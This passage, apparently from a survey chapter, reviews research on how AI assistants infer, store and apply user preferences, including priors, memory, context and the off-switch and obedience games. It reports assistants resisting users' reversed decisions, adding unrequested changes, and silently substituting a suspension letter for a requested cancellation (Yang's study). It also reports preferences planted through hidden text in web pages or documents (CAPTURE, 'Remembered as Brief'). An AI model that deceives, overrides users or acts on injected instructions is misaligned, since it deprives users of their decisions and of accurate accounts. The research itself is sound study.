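*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (2026) tested newer models on a different task, in which personal assistants choose software tools for users who mildly prefer some tools to others. It measured regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice. When a separate program applied statistics about the user's past choices directly, regret with GPT-5.2 was about 257. When GPT-5.2 received the same statistics in its prompt and made the choice itself, regret rose to 327. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B showed the same pattern, so larger and later models can still fail, as Gemma did, to use information they have.

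In conversation, newer models do act on the preferences a user has revealed, sometimes even after the user has changed them. Dey and colleagues found that models mostly acted on a user's presumed preference in 83% of replies when it was well established, and in 52% when the user had since revised it. Of the eight models, only Claude Opus 4.7 asked about a revised preference more often than it acted on the presumed one, at 36% of replies versus 34%. *HorizonBench* (2026) reports weaker evidence of the same tendency. Across 25 models, 29.2% of wrong answers matched a preference the user had dropped, compared with the 25% expected from random errors.

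Models can still change their positions during a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Griffiths, 2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Those were opinions rather than estimates of a user's tastes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the difficulty is in adjusting by the right amount for the evidence.

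### Examples that contradict a model's expectations

Researchers have studied the conflict between expectation and evidence most directly by flipping labels. They fill the prompt with examples whose labels are all reversed, such as favorable film reviews marked "negative", and then give the model a new review to label. If the model calls a favorable review "negative", it is following the examples rather than its expectations.

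*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reports results from this test on six language tasks, with 16 examples for each label. Small models hardly changed their answers, while large ones mostly followed the examples. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% correct with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones; a model that followed the examples perfectly would have scored about 10%. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to the level of guessing, as if the examples had cancelled their expectations without replacing them.

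Lu and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had extra training to follow instructions. With all labels reversed, the best of the original PaLM models went as low as 31%, but none of the instruction-trained versions fell below chance. The instruction-trained versions were better, however, at learning from examples with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". The extra training had made the models quicker to pick up a new pattern when they had no expectation about it, but slower when the pattern contradicted what they expected. If the same holds for preferences, an assistant might easily learn a user's arbitrary habits, such as how they name their files, but struggle to learn a taste contrary to what most people want.

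Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight later models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and concluded that prompts cannot make models of this size give up the usual meanings of labels. The main figure offered for this conclusion is a rate of zero, but it would be zero for any model because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. The other figures are more informative. After eight reversed examples, Llama 3.1 8B followed the reversed labels on about half of the film reviews, and 21% of the time on topic classification, which has more than two labels.

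Following the examples half the time is a large change for a model that was right about 90% of the time without them, even though it amounts to guessing on a two-way choice. Accuracy on the reviews was also still falling as reversed examples were added. One example lowered it by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. The test may have used too few examples to show whether the model would switch.

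A theory of how examples change a model's behaviour gives some reason to think so. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats the examples in a prompt as evidence for one way of behaving over another. As in the odds calculation for the traveller, the odds of the unusual behaviour start low and each example raises them. The probability hardly moves at first, then rises steeply around 50% and levels off. The researchers tested this mainly by prompting models with up to 128 answers that fitted an unlikely personality, such as a narcissistic one. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' behaviour on data not used to fit it.

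The formula differs from the textbook calculation only in that it counts N examples as N raised to some power below one. If the power were one half, for example, four bookings would count as two, and nine as three. With the 5% prior and 80% reliability assumed earlier, the assistant would then need five long bookings instead of three before it thought a taste for long flights more likely than not. With a prior of 0.1%, it would need 25 instead of five. A low prior therefore raises the number of bookings needed much more when each new booking counts for less than the last.

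A model is right to discount repeated bookings that come from one decision, but if it discounts all repeated evidence in the same way, it will also discount independent bookings.

Flipped labels are also an imperfect stand-in for preferences. They require a model to use a word against its meaning, while a taste for long flights contradicts only a statistical expectation. A model that fails to follow flipped labels might still follow an unusual preference.

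*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) is closer to the traveller's case because its surprising examples follow a rule of their own. The researchers showed 14 models examples that fitted a simple rule, except for three that a richer rule would explain. After those three exceptions, a Bayesian predictor that initially gave the richer rule even a 0.5% chance would make more than 80% of the full shift in its predictions. The models made between 9% and 43% of it. No choice of prior reproduced their pattern of responses, so a low prior for the richer rule does not explain why they shifted so little.

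The models also changed their predictions for cases where the richer rule and the simple rule agree. They reacted to the simple rule's failure without learning when it fails. Suppose the traveller books long flights only when they can sleep on board. An assistant with this fault would become less sure about every trip, including short daytime ones, and would still not confidently recommend the long flight for the next overnight trip.

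### How much evidence stands behind a belief

Two assistants can make the same prediction about the traveller but revise it very differently after the next booking. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a belief's content (what it predicts now) from its weight (how much new evidence it would take to change it).

They used coin tosses, where the right answer is easy to compute. An observer who starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and has seen k heads in n tosses, should predict heads on the next toss with this probability:

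*P(heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)*

An observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both estimate a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%, because the second observer's estimate has more weight. For an ideal observer, the weight equals the number of tosses seen, whether the observer read them one by one or as a total.

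The way evidence was presented made a great deal of difference to how language models weighed it. Li and colleagues gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the same 64 coin tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. They then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. The original tosses should have carried the weight of 64 tosses, but they carried the weight of 20 to 53 as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary, depending on the model. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In another test, the prompt stated only how likely heads was. Under one wording of the question, no new evidence changed the model's estimate, while under another, the stated rate carried the weight of 54 tosses.

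Samanta and colleagues saw related errors in their own coin task, which used 100 tosses. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

This matters for assistants that remember their users, because they often store a short note instead of the full history. The note "prefers long flights" records a belief but not how much evidence supports it. It would be the same after three bookings as after thirty, and a model might keep relying on it despite new evidence or drop it after one short flight. Li and colleagues found a simple remedy, at least for coin tosses. When a model first wrote the counts into its reasoning, it weighted the 64 tosses like 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The model followed the written counts even when they were wrong, so the remedy depends on counting correctly. A note such as "long flight on 3 of 3 trips, all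 for work" would give an assistant more to reason with, including a possible link between work and the choice.

### What models fill in from a thin profile

In a first conversation, an assistant may have only a few facts about the user and no choices to learn from. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, examined what models do with such facts. They wrote or collected 150 fictional users, gave 12 models three facts about each, and set the models six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, then judged whether the facts supported each claim about the user in the replies. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 95% of a sample of 400 claims.

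Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims went beyond the facts. The newer and larger models were only slightly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate at 35.1%, and GPT-5.5 was at 38.5%. On average, 10.5% of claims relied on stereotypes about a group and 31.1% had no basis. In one example, the user is a software engineer who went rock climbing and has a clumsy cat, and the model adds that they are probably single and enjoy indie rock.

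Some of these inventions come from the tasks, since nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without making things up. The rate of invention ranged from 27% for gifts to 59% for more imaginative tasks. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how often an assistant that recommends flights would invent things.

A third of the fictional users fitted a stereotype, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and another third went against one, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. Unsupported claims made up 44.8% of the total for stereotypical users and 37.0% for counter-stereotypical ones, and the share was higher for stereotypical users in all 12 models. Perhaps a familiar combination of facts more readily suggests a type of person, with details to match.

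If so, unusual facts restrain a model somewhat. But the rate doesn't show which users are better served, because the judge counted a claim as unsupported whether or not it was true of the user. Guesses based on a stereotype are more likely to be true of someone who fits it, so a model could make fewer unsupported claims about the powerlifting teacher and still be wrong about him more often.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, as each of 1,000 respondents would. They then compared the models' answers with the respondents' real ones. The models answered first with no information about the person, and then with a profile of facts such as age, education and occupation. The profile improved the match with the real answers in five of the seven models.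 For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

The profile also moved the answers closer to the middle of the person's group. For 80.8% of respondents, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers were. The same comparison between real people from the same group gave a figure of about 50%. The researchers conclude that models gain accuracy by stereotyping.

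If an assistant knows only a person's age, education and occupation, it is sensible to guess the centre of the group, and that guess will be more typical than most real people. The profiles gave the models no evidence about the individual to ignore. Guessing the centre becomes a fault when an assistant keeps doing it after receiving such evidence.

Zhong and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the profile with a simulated conversation, about careers or investments, that gradually revealed the same background facts. The pull towards the group weakened, and for GPT-5.1 the figure fell from 80.8% to 32.4%. But GPT-5.1's answers did not become more accurate. Their correlation with people's real answers was 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones, both lower than with no information. Qwen 2.5 72B did better after either conversation than with no information,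 though worse than with the profile. An assistant can move away from the typical answer without getting closer to the user's own, and a developer who measured only the variety of its answers would miss this.

### When common sense stops being enough

Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, studied how the balance between common sense and user feedback changed for household robots as feedback accumulated. They interviewed five people aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each. For every task, participants said whether the robot should do it now, do it later, remind them, or leave it alone, and they often gave a reason. Participants agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. One was glad to let the robot mix cake batter, while another refused because they were particular about cooking.

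The researchers compared two ways of predicting these preferences. In the first, they gave GPT-4 the person's earlier answers and reasons in a prompt and asked it to predict the answer for a new task. The second, their own system TAACo, uses GPT-4 only to rate how well general concepts apply to a task, such as whether the task is mundane or an object is fragile. A separate small model, trained only on one person's feedback, then learns which concepts matter to that person.

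With only about ten answers to learn from, GPT-4 and TAACo did about equally well. Patel and Chernova attribute GPT-4's early performance to its common sense, which is useful for guessing common preferences. TAACo pulled ahead as answers accumulated. With 40 answers, it predicted 71% of preferences correctly, a relative improvement of 16% over GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 at about 61%. GPT-4 had the same information, so, like Gemma with the flights, it made less use of the evidence than it could have.

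GPT-4 and TAACo also made different kinds of mistakes. GPT-4 mostly erred by doing tasks that the person wanted the robot to leave alone. In one case, a person who enjoyed making food did not want help with a smoothie, but GPT-4 chose to make it immediately, on the grounds that smoothies are food preparation. TAACo made this mistake on only 9% of tasks. It more often left a task undone when the person wanted help, which is usually easier for a user with unusual wishes to correct.

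This evidence is limited, since the sample was five people, GPT-4 is several generations old, and TAACo was the researchers' own system. TAACo's design is still instructive because it uses common sense to describe the options and the person's own feedback to decide which descriptions matter, so it does not have to weigh an unusual taste against a typical one.

The reasons people gave also helped. When the researchers trained TAACo on the answers without the reasons, its accuracy fell from 71% to 64%. Knowing why someone refused help with the batter makes it easier to predict that they will refuse help with the omelette too.

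Typical expectations can still affect TAACo's predictions through the task descriptions. GPT-4 rates the concepts the same way for every user, and some of its ratings were strange, such as treating a pot as an object that involves an open flame. People also disagree about whether being particular about food extends to cake batter. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's ratings with the participants' own wherever they had them, accuracy rose from 71% to 89%. More than half of TAACo's errors with GPT-4's ratings therefore came from common-sense task descriptions that the person did not agree with.

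## How far a demonstrated preference should carry to other situations and later times

An assistant can also apply what it learns from a user's choices too widely. Suppose it has correctly concluded that the traveller likes the nine-hour flights they keep booking for work. The three bookings are still weak evidence about what to recommend for a family holiday, whether to suggest a slow train to a conference, or whether to expect the same taste next year.

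### Narrow and broad rules

If all three trips were for work, the bookings fit two rules equally well. The broad rule is that the traveller prefers long flights on every trip, and the narrow rule is that they prefer long flights for work and short ones otherwise. Under the earlier 80% assumption, both rules give each booking the same probability, so more work trips won't show which rule is right. An assistant that considers the two rules equally likely should put the chance of a long flight at 80% for the next work trip but only 50% for a holiday (the average of 80% and 20%).

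A holiday booking would help distinguish between the rules. One long holiday flight would raise the probability of the broad rule from 50% to 80%, and a second would raise it to 94%. Until then, the assistant has only its prior. Most people prefer short flights, so there is a case for assuming this traveller does too wherever they haven't yet shown a preference. If the traveller turns out to like long flights everywhere, the assistant will have made only one or two poor holiday recommendations.

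The assistant can do better if it knows why the traveller books long flights, because different reasons carry over to different situations.

| Reason for the long work flights | Family holiday | Nine-hour train | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs quiet hours to finish a report | Probably not | Yes, if it is quiet | Only if there is another report |
| Collects frequent-flyer points | Yes, if the flight earns them | No | Until the scheme ends |
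| Stops to see a daughter on the way | Only through her city | Only through her city | Until she moves |
| Enjoys being in the air | Probably, if the family agrees | No | Probably |

The features in the assistant's reward function therefore matter as much as their weights. A positive weight on duration and a positive weight on uninterrupted hours both fit the three flights perfectly, but only the weight on duration will favour a nine-hour train journey with four changes.

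### Preferences that belong to one context

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can match preferences to the right context. Its 756 histories each contain eight past conversations between a simulated user and an assistant, followed by a new request. In one example, a researcher wants papers with Dr. Chen to focus on classical methods but papers with Dr. Park to embrace computational ones. The user never states the preference outright, but criticizes the assistant's drafts until one satisfies it. In a third of the histories, the user has an opposite preference in another context, and in another third, the user previously had the opposite preference in the same context.

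The models had to infer which preference applied to the new request. Precision measured how much of what a model inferred was part of that preference, and recall measured how much of the preference the model found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision and recall of the ten models, at 49.1% and 64.6%, so about half of what it inferred wasn't part of the preference.

When the researchers removed the irrelevant conversations, scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points for most models, and Claude's precision reached 69.6%. Much of the difficulty was evidently in identifying which past conversations mattered. Kim and colleagues also read 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had taken a preference from the wrong context in 86% of its answers. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40%, but in 50% it only repeated what the request said or what common sense suggested. In these answers,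 DeepSeek-R1 mostly generalized too far from the user's past, while Llama more often ignored it.

These models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures are probably out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared. One of these effects was models' difficulty finding facts in the middle of a long text, which may well have contributed to the *CUPID* results.

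Assistants still confuse one context with another. *Why Bother Me Again?* (October 2026), a test of personal assistants, found that keeping notes in files helped an assistant follow changes over time but did not help it tell two contexts apart. In one case, the assistant filed a rule from one context under a general heading. When the user corrected it during a work session, the assistant recorded the correction as a small exception to the general rule.

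*HabitusMem* (2026) gives each stored preference a separate field for its scope. In its example, a user says they have "really gotten into jasmine tea lately". Buying the tea again for themselves supports the preference, while buying it as a birthday present for their sister leaves it unchanged. Records with explicit fields kept distinctions that plain notes lost, but the models reading the records didn't always apply those distinctions. When the user had withdrawn a preference and the record showed this, one model still answered only one of ten questions correctly, and another answered only two.

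### Changes the user never announces

A change in preference over time can be harder to notice than a change of context, because users often don't mention it. A traveller who has a baby may stop wanting nine-hour flights without telling the assistant. But they may mention the baby, and the assistant could infer the change from that.

*HorizonBench* tests whether models can infer from a life event that a preference has changed, using simulated users and six months of conversation. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model must then choose which of five replies she would now want. The most accurate of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than random guessing. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept only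 questions that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history. Models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had other causes.

In a smaller experiment in the same work, the researchers gave the models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions about changed preferences. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 answered 58%, slightly less than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models often failed to infer the change even when they had the relevant facts. By comparison, the majority of three human annotators picked the intended new preference 86.7% of the time on a sample of 60 questions.

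A paper from December 2026 found a much larger gap. The figures here come from an AI-written summary of the paper, Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), so they deserve some caution. Across 27,720 test items, nine models followed preference changes almost perfectly when the user stated them. When a life event only implied the change, the models were right between 2.2% and 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. Neither conversation length nor a lack of reasoning time explained the failure. Some models correctly worked out what the event meant for the user but were no more likely than the others to act on it. Similarly, Gemma could rate a user's preferences and then recommend the wrong flight.

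Accuracy rose by 52 points when the researchers presented the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation, but the models also began to override preferences that users had explicitly stated. The low scores therefore depend heavily on how much weight the framing gives to the user's first statement, and they don't establish a fixed limit on what the models can infer.

Both tests concentrate on events that changed a preference, but most events don't. *HorizonBench* also reports a 13-week study of 160 people. Participants planned a new experience, named six preferences it might affect, and rated them before and after. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A given preference was therefore part of such a shift after about 6% to 15% of events. Some of that movement may be inconsistency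 in how people fill in surveys. Having a baby is presumably more disruptive than most of the experiences people planned, but an assistant that discarded old preferences at every piece of news would usually be wrong.

### A change of taste or a corrupted memory

An assistant that remembers its users may also have a new preference on record that the user never held. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has noted that a user likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, it reads a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in short team meetings, or may be being sarcastic after a long answer. The sentence may also come from an attacker who hid it in a document the assistant was asked to read.

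There is a practical risk that an assistant will act on a preference its user never expressed. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), researchers planted a preference for short answers with a single line in a web page. Gemini and DeepSeek acted on it almost every time, while Haiku and Luna ignored it. A travel assistant that reads its user's email could pick up a false preference for a particular airline in the same way.

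Assistants commonly rely on two simple clues: how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference, and which channel the new statement came through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only these clues:

*share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ*

Here δ measures how well the clues distinguish genuine changes from the best imitation an attacker can produce. It is 0 if the two look identical and 1 if they never overlap. If δ is 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 80%, so a rule that accepts only 10% of planted claims will reject at least 70% of genuine changes. The rest of the user's history can help against a given attacker, since a sudden change of taste may fit some histories better than others. Asking the user can also help, because the answer adds new information.

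When a user's statement contradicts a stored preference, the CAPTURE system can keep the old preference, add a new one, replace the old one, limit the old one to a particular context, set the new claim aside until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. If someone wants brevity only in team meetings, the system should limit the preference to that context, which a memory that stores one flat list of preferences can't do.

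| Method | Genuine changes followed | Planted preferences acted on | Sarcasm, typos and weak hints accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the most recent information | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Accept only trusted sources | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

These results come from 480 episodes that the researchers simulated themselves. An attacker who could study the system and adapt raised the success rate of planted preferences from 11.5% to 24.7%. Against this attacker, the trusted-sources rule was slightly safer. About half of the successful attacks in the main test occurred when the user pasted text from an outside document into the conversation, so the attacker's sentence reached the assistant labelled as the user's own.

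CAPTURE also lowers confidence in a preference over time, at a rate that depends on the type of preference. After t days without confirmation, confidence is multiplied by exp(−γt), apart from a learned adjustment. The rate γ is 0.01 for stable values, 0.1 for preferences tied to a context, and 0.5 for passing goals. After 30 days, about 74% of the confidence in a stable value remains, but only 5% for a contextual preference and almost nothing for a passing goal.

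These rates would work poorly for the traveller. If the traveller flies for work every three months, the assistant would keep about 0.01% of its original confidence in a preference tied to work trips by the next booking, even though the traveller had no chance to confirm it in between. Lowering confidence as time passes makes sense for a habit the user could show every day. For rare choices, an assistant should lower its confidence when the user passes up a chance to repeat the choice, or when it learns that their circumstances have changed.

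### When the history outweighs the latest instruction

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studies assistants that hold on to an old understanding of the user even after the user has given a clear new instruction. Yang calls this lock-in. The assistant gives too much weight to who the user has been instead of what they say now, which Yang describes as a counterpart to sycophancy.

In the main test, six models each spent ten rounds discussing a manager's earlier decision to remove an employee called Alex. The simulated manager then reversed course and asked for a message to carry out the new decision. For example, after a discussion that favoured the removal, the manager asked for a letter offering Alex the job back. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only four, and usually asked the manager to explain or reconsider first. When five of the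 models received the same requests without the earlier discussion, they fulfilled all 130. The resistance therefore came from the discussion rather than a general objection to the request.

Of the 197 messages the models produced, 36% contained changes the user hadn't requested, mostly added apologies or softer wording. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. Nine of 90 responses carried out the decision as stated, while 36 described the plan to go public as only paused or delayed.

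Yang then tested how such responses affect people. In a scripted investment scenario, 360 participants decided to withdraw their money and asked an assistant for a cancellation letter. When the assistant complied, 88% sent the letter. When it openly questioned or resisted the decision, between 47% and 60% sent one. Even when it first asked whether participants wanted to hear its view, only 61% sent one. But every letter people sent in these groups was the cancellation they had requested.

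In the remaining group, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without telling participants. In this group, 87% sent a letter, and 75% sent the suspension letter. The group rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the compliant assistant. Eleven of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants could request changes but couldn't edit the letter themselves, which may have made the substitution more effective than it would be in ordinary use.

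A new instruction isn't always a lasting preference either. Even when the assistant simply complied, 43% of participants later said they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it. Users can also ask an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang collected a public report from a programmer who had told an assistant never to write complete code for a project, because they wanted to learn. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece of code, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. This case is different because the programmer had said how long the preference should last.

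### What a misplaced profile costs

Even an accurate profile can make answers worse when the assistant applies it too broadly. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for advice on 100 open questions on behalf of 50 fictional people. They pooled the answers into a list of about 20 options per question and marked those that would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the useful options when it had no personal information, but only 35.1% when it had the person's profile and excerpts from past conversations. The other models fell to between 22% and 51%.

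Someone who wants advice may be glad to get three good suggestions instead of 15, but the models left out options that the researchers' method had judged useful to that particular person. Which options they left out also varied with traits such as gender, age and physical health, so the models were not simply shortening their answers to save the reader time.

Wang and colleagues tried asking the models to consider whether the personal information was relevant before answering. This greatly reduced pointless references to the profile. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91, where 100 means no such references. The instruction did much less to restore the missing options. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned 45.4% of the useful options, up from 39.1% but still far below the 86.5% it mentioned when given no personal information. Evidently, a model can stop mentioning a user's profile while the profile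 still narrows its advice.

In *Remembered as Brief*, a stored preference for short answers led some models to leave out critical information, usually with no sign of the omission, so users may not notice it. A preference for brief replies is about style and should not determine whether the assistant mentions that a connecting flight requires a visa.

People do not always want an assistant to use what it remembers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users compared replies written with and without stored memories. When they had a strong preference, they chose the reply without memories 55% of the time. Automatic evaluators favoured the replies with memories more often than the users did, so a developer who relied on such evaluators would probably make an assistant use its memory too much.

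Leaving out options also weakens the evidence the assistant learns from. Suppose it has concluded from three work trips that the traveller prefers long flights, so it lists only long flights for the family holiday. The traveller books one, but this doesn't show that they prefer long flights, because the list had no short ones. If the assistant counts the booking as a fourth demonstration, its own omission has made it more confident in the broad rule. Keeping a five-hour flight on the list would let the traveller's choice count as evidence.

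## When to follow the user and when to override

Suppose the traveller tells the assistant to book the nine-hour flight, and the assistant estimates that they would be happier on the five-hour one. The assistant can defer to the traveller, or override them and book the shorter flight. A poor recommendation does little harm, because the traveller can pick something else, but an override takes the decision away from them. The assistant therefore has to judge its own reliability as well as the traveller's.

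### The assistance game and the off switch

Researchers often study this decision as an assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, two agents share an objective, but only the human knows the preferences behind it (*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, 2026). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles for the assistant: its only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

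In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a game to work out when a machine should let a person stop it. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones.

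Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to move the traveller to the five-hour flight. It estimates an 80% chance that the change would benefit the traveller by 10 points and a 20% chance that it would harm them by 20. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average (8 minus 4). Waiting for the traveller's answer is worth 8 if they never err, because they reject the change whenever it would hurt them. If they give the wrong answer 10% of the time, waiting is still worth 6.8, and it remains better than acting at once as long as they err less than a third of the time.

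A more confident assistant has less reason to wait. At 98% instead of 80%, acting at once is worth 9.4 points, and waiting for a traveller who errs 10% of the time is worth only about 8.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the case where the machine's uncertainty follows a normal distribution:

*incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c*

Here μ is the machine's average estimate of the action's value and σ² is the variance of that estimate. The term s measures how steeply the person's chance of approving an action rises with its value, and c is the probability that the person reverses what the machine would have done. The machine should wait when the result is positive. An autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's approval is weak evidence of whether the car is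 driving well.

Under the formula, deference depends on the machine's uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a machine that learns from the choices of a person with limited judgement. Such a machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. But designers can't simply add uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an assistant that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of options it has to choose among.

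The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the machine should sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. Old code is worth 3 points on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth 5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer. If all four combinations are equally likely and the assistant always waits for approval, the pair can average at most 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new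 code, they average 1.75.

If either the user or the assistant knows everything the other knows, that party can safely make every decision. But a traveller knows how nine hours in the air feels, and the assistant may know that the connecting airport has closed. Garber and colleagues also show that when one party can pass on everything it has observed, the other can decide alone. The assistant can report the closure in a sentence, while the traveller would struggle to convey their tastes as completely. This is a reason for the assistant to report the closure and leave the booking to the traveller.

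### What blind obedience gives up

In *The Off-Switch Game* the person only approves or stops a proposal. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a person who gives orders. In each round the user orders one of several options, and the assistant, which has seen every order so far, carries out whichever option it chooses. Only the user knows the weights in their reward function. Two quantities describe the assistant:

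*obedience = P(the assistant does what the user ordered)*

*autonomy advantage = E[value of the assistant's action − value of the ordered action]*

A blindly obedient assistant has an obedience of 1 and an autonomy advantage of 0. To gain any advantage, an assistant must sometimes disobey.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible assistant never has a negative advantage over simply obeying. It chooses the option with the highest expected value under its posterior, which already includes the order as evidence. The ordered option is always available, so the assistant departs from the order only when it expects another option to be better. Its model is assumed to be correct, so these expectations are right on average.

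This assistant obeys every order only if the user is perfectly rational. Each order from such a user rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better, so the ordered option is best under all the remaining reward functions and under their average. If the user sometimes errs, the assistant eventually learns the weights well enough to recognise the errors, and from then on it obeys only the orders that are best for the user. When the user errs more often, the eventual advantage over always obeying is larger but takes longer to arrive, because the user's orders are poorer evidence about the weights.

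The guarantee is an average over all the users the prior describes, so atypical users can still lose a lot. Suppose, as before, that 5% of travellers prefer long flights and everyone orders the kind they prefer 80% of the time, and that only booking the right kind matters. A blindly obedient assistant books the right kind 80% of the time. On the first trip, the best assistant books a short flight whatever the traveller orders, because even if they order a long one, there is only a 17% chance that they prefer long flights. It is right for the 95% of travellers who prefer short flights, which gives it an autonomy advantage of 15 percentage points.

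For people who like long flights, the same assistant always gets their flight wrong on the first two trips and gets it right about 51% of the time on the third. The seventh trip is the first on which they do better than they would if the assistant blindly obeyed them. The assistant's model is perfectly accurate and the theorem holds on every trip.

### An assistant without a prior

A maximum-likelihood assistant picks the reward function under which the user's orders were most probable and ignores how common that reward function is. After one order for a long flight, it concludes that the traveller likes long flights, and it books one.

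Milli and colleagues prove this in general for a noisily rational user. The maximum-likelihood assistant follows a first order whenever some reward function in its model would make that order the best choice. (The proof needs a cap on the size of the weights, because otherwise larger weights would always fit a single order slightly better.) If this assistant refuses a first order, so does every other assistant that acts on an estimate of the user's weights. An assistant that uses a prior may also refuse a first order that the maximum-likelihood assistant would follow, because a strong enough prior can outweigh the order, as it did on the traveller's first trip.

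An assistant that ignores the prior can still eventually override the traveller. If the traveller orders long, long and then short, it books a long flight despite the third order. But it overrides the traveller only because of their own earlier orders, whereas the assistant with a prior can do so because of what other people want. Ignoring the prior also loses the whole 15-point advantage on the first trip.

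The maximum-likelihood assistant is also less affected by a wrong guess about how reliable the user is. Milli and colleagues divide by β, so a larger β means a noisier user, the reverse of the softmax formula given earlier. A mistake about β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, so the assistant acts as it would have anyway. An assistant with a prior has to decide how much evidence outweighs that prior, and this decision depends heavily on its guess about β, as in the earlier odds calculation.

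### When the model lacks a feature

All of this assumes that the assistant's model includes the user's real reward function. Milli and colleagues give an example of an order that no reward function in the model fits. Three options have two features each, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the options score −(w₁ + w₂), 0 and w₁ + w₂. The third option scores highest when the weights add up to more than zero, and the first does when they add up to less, so the middle option can never beat both of the others. An assistant that acts on its estimate of the weights will never carry out an order for the middle option, however often the user repeats the order.

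Suppose an assistant scores flights of five, seven and nine hours by duration alone, and the traveller orders the seven-hour flight because it stops in the city where their daughter lives. No weight on duration would give that flight the highest score, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books one of the others. If the assistant also scored whether a flight stops in that city, a large enough weight on the stop would put the seven-hour flight first.

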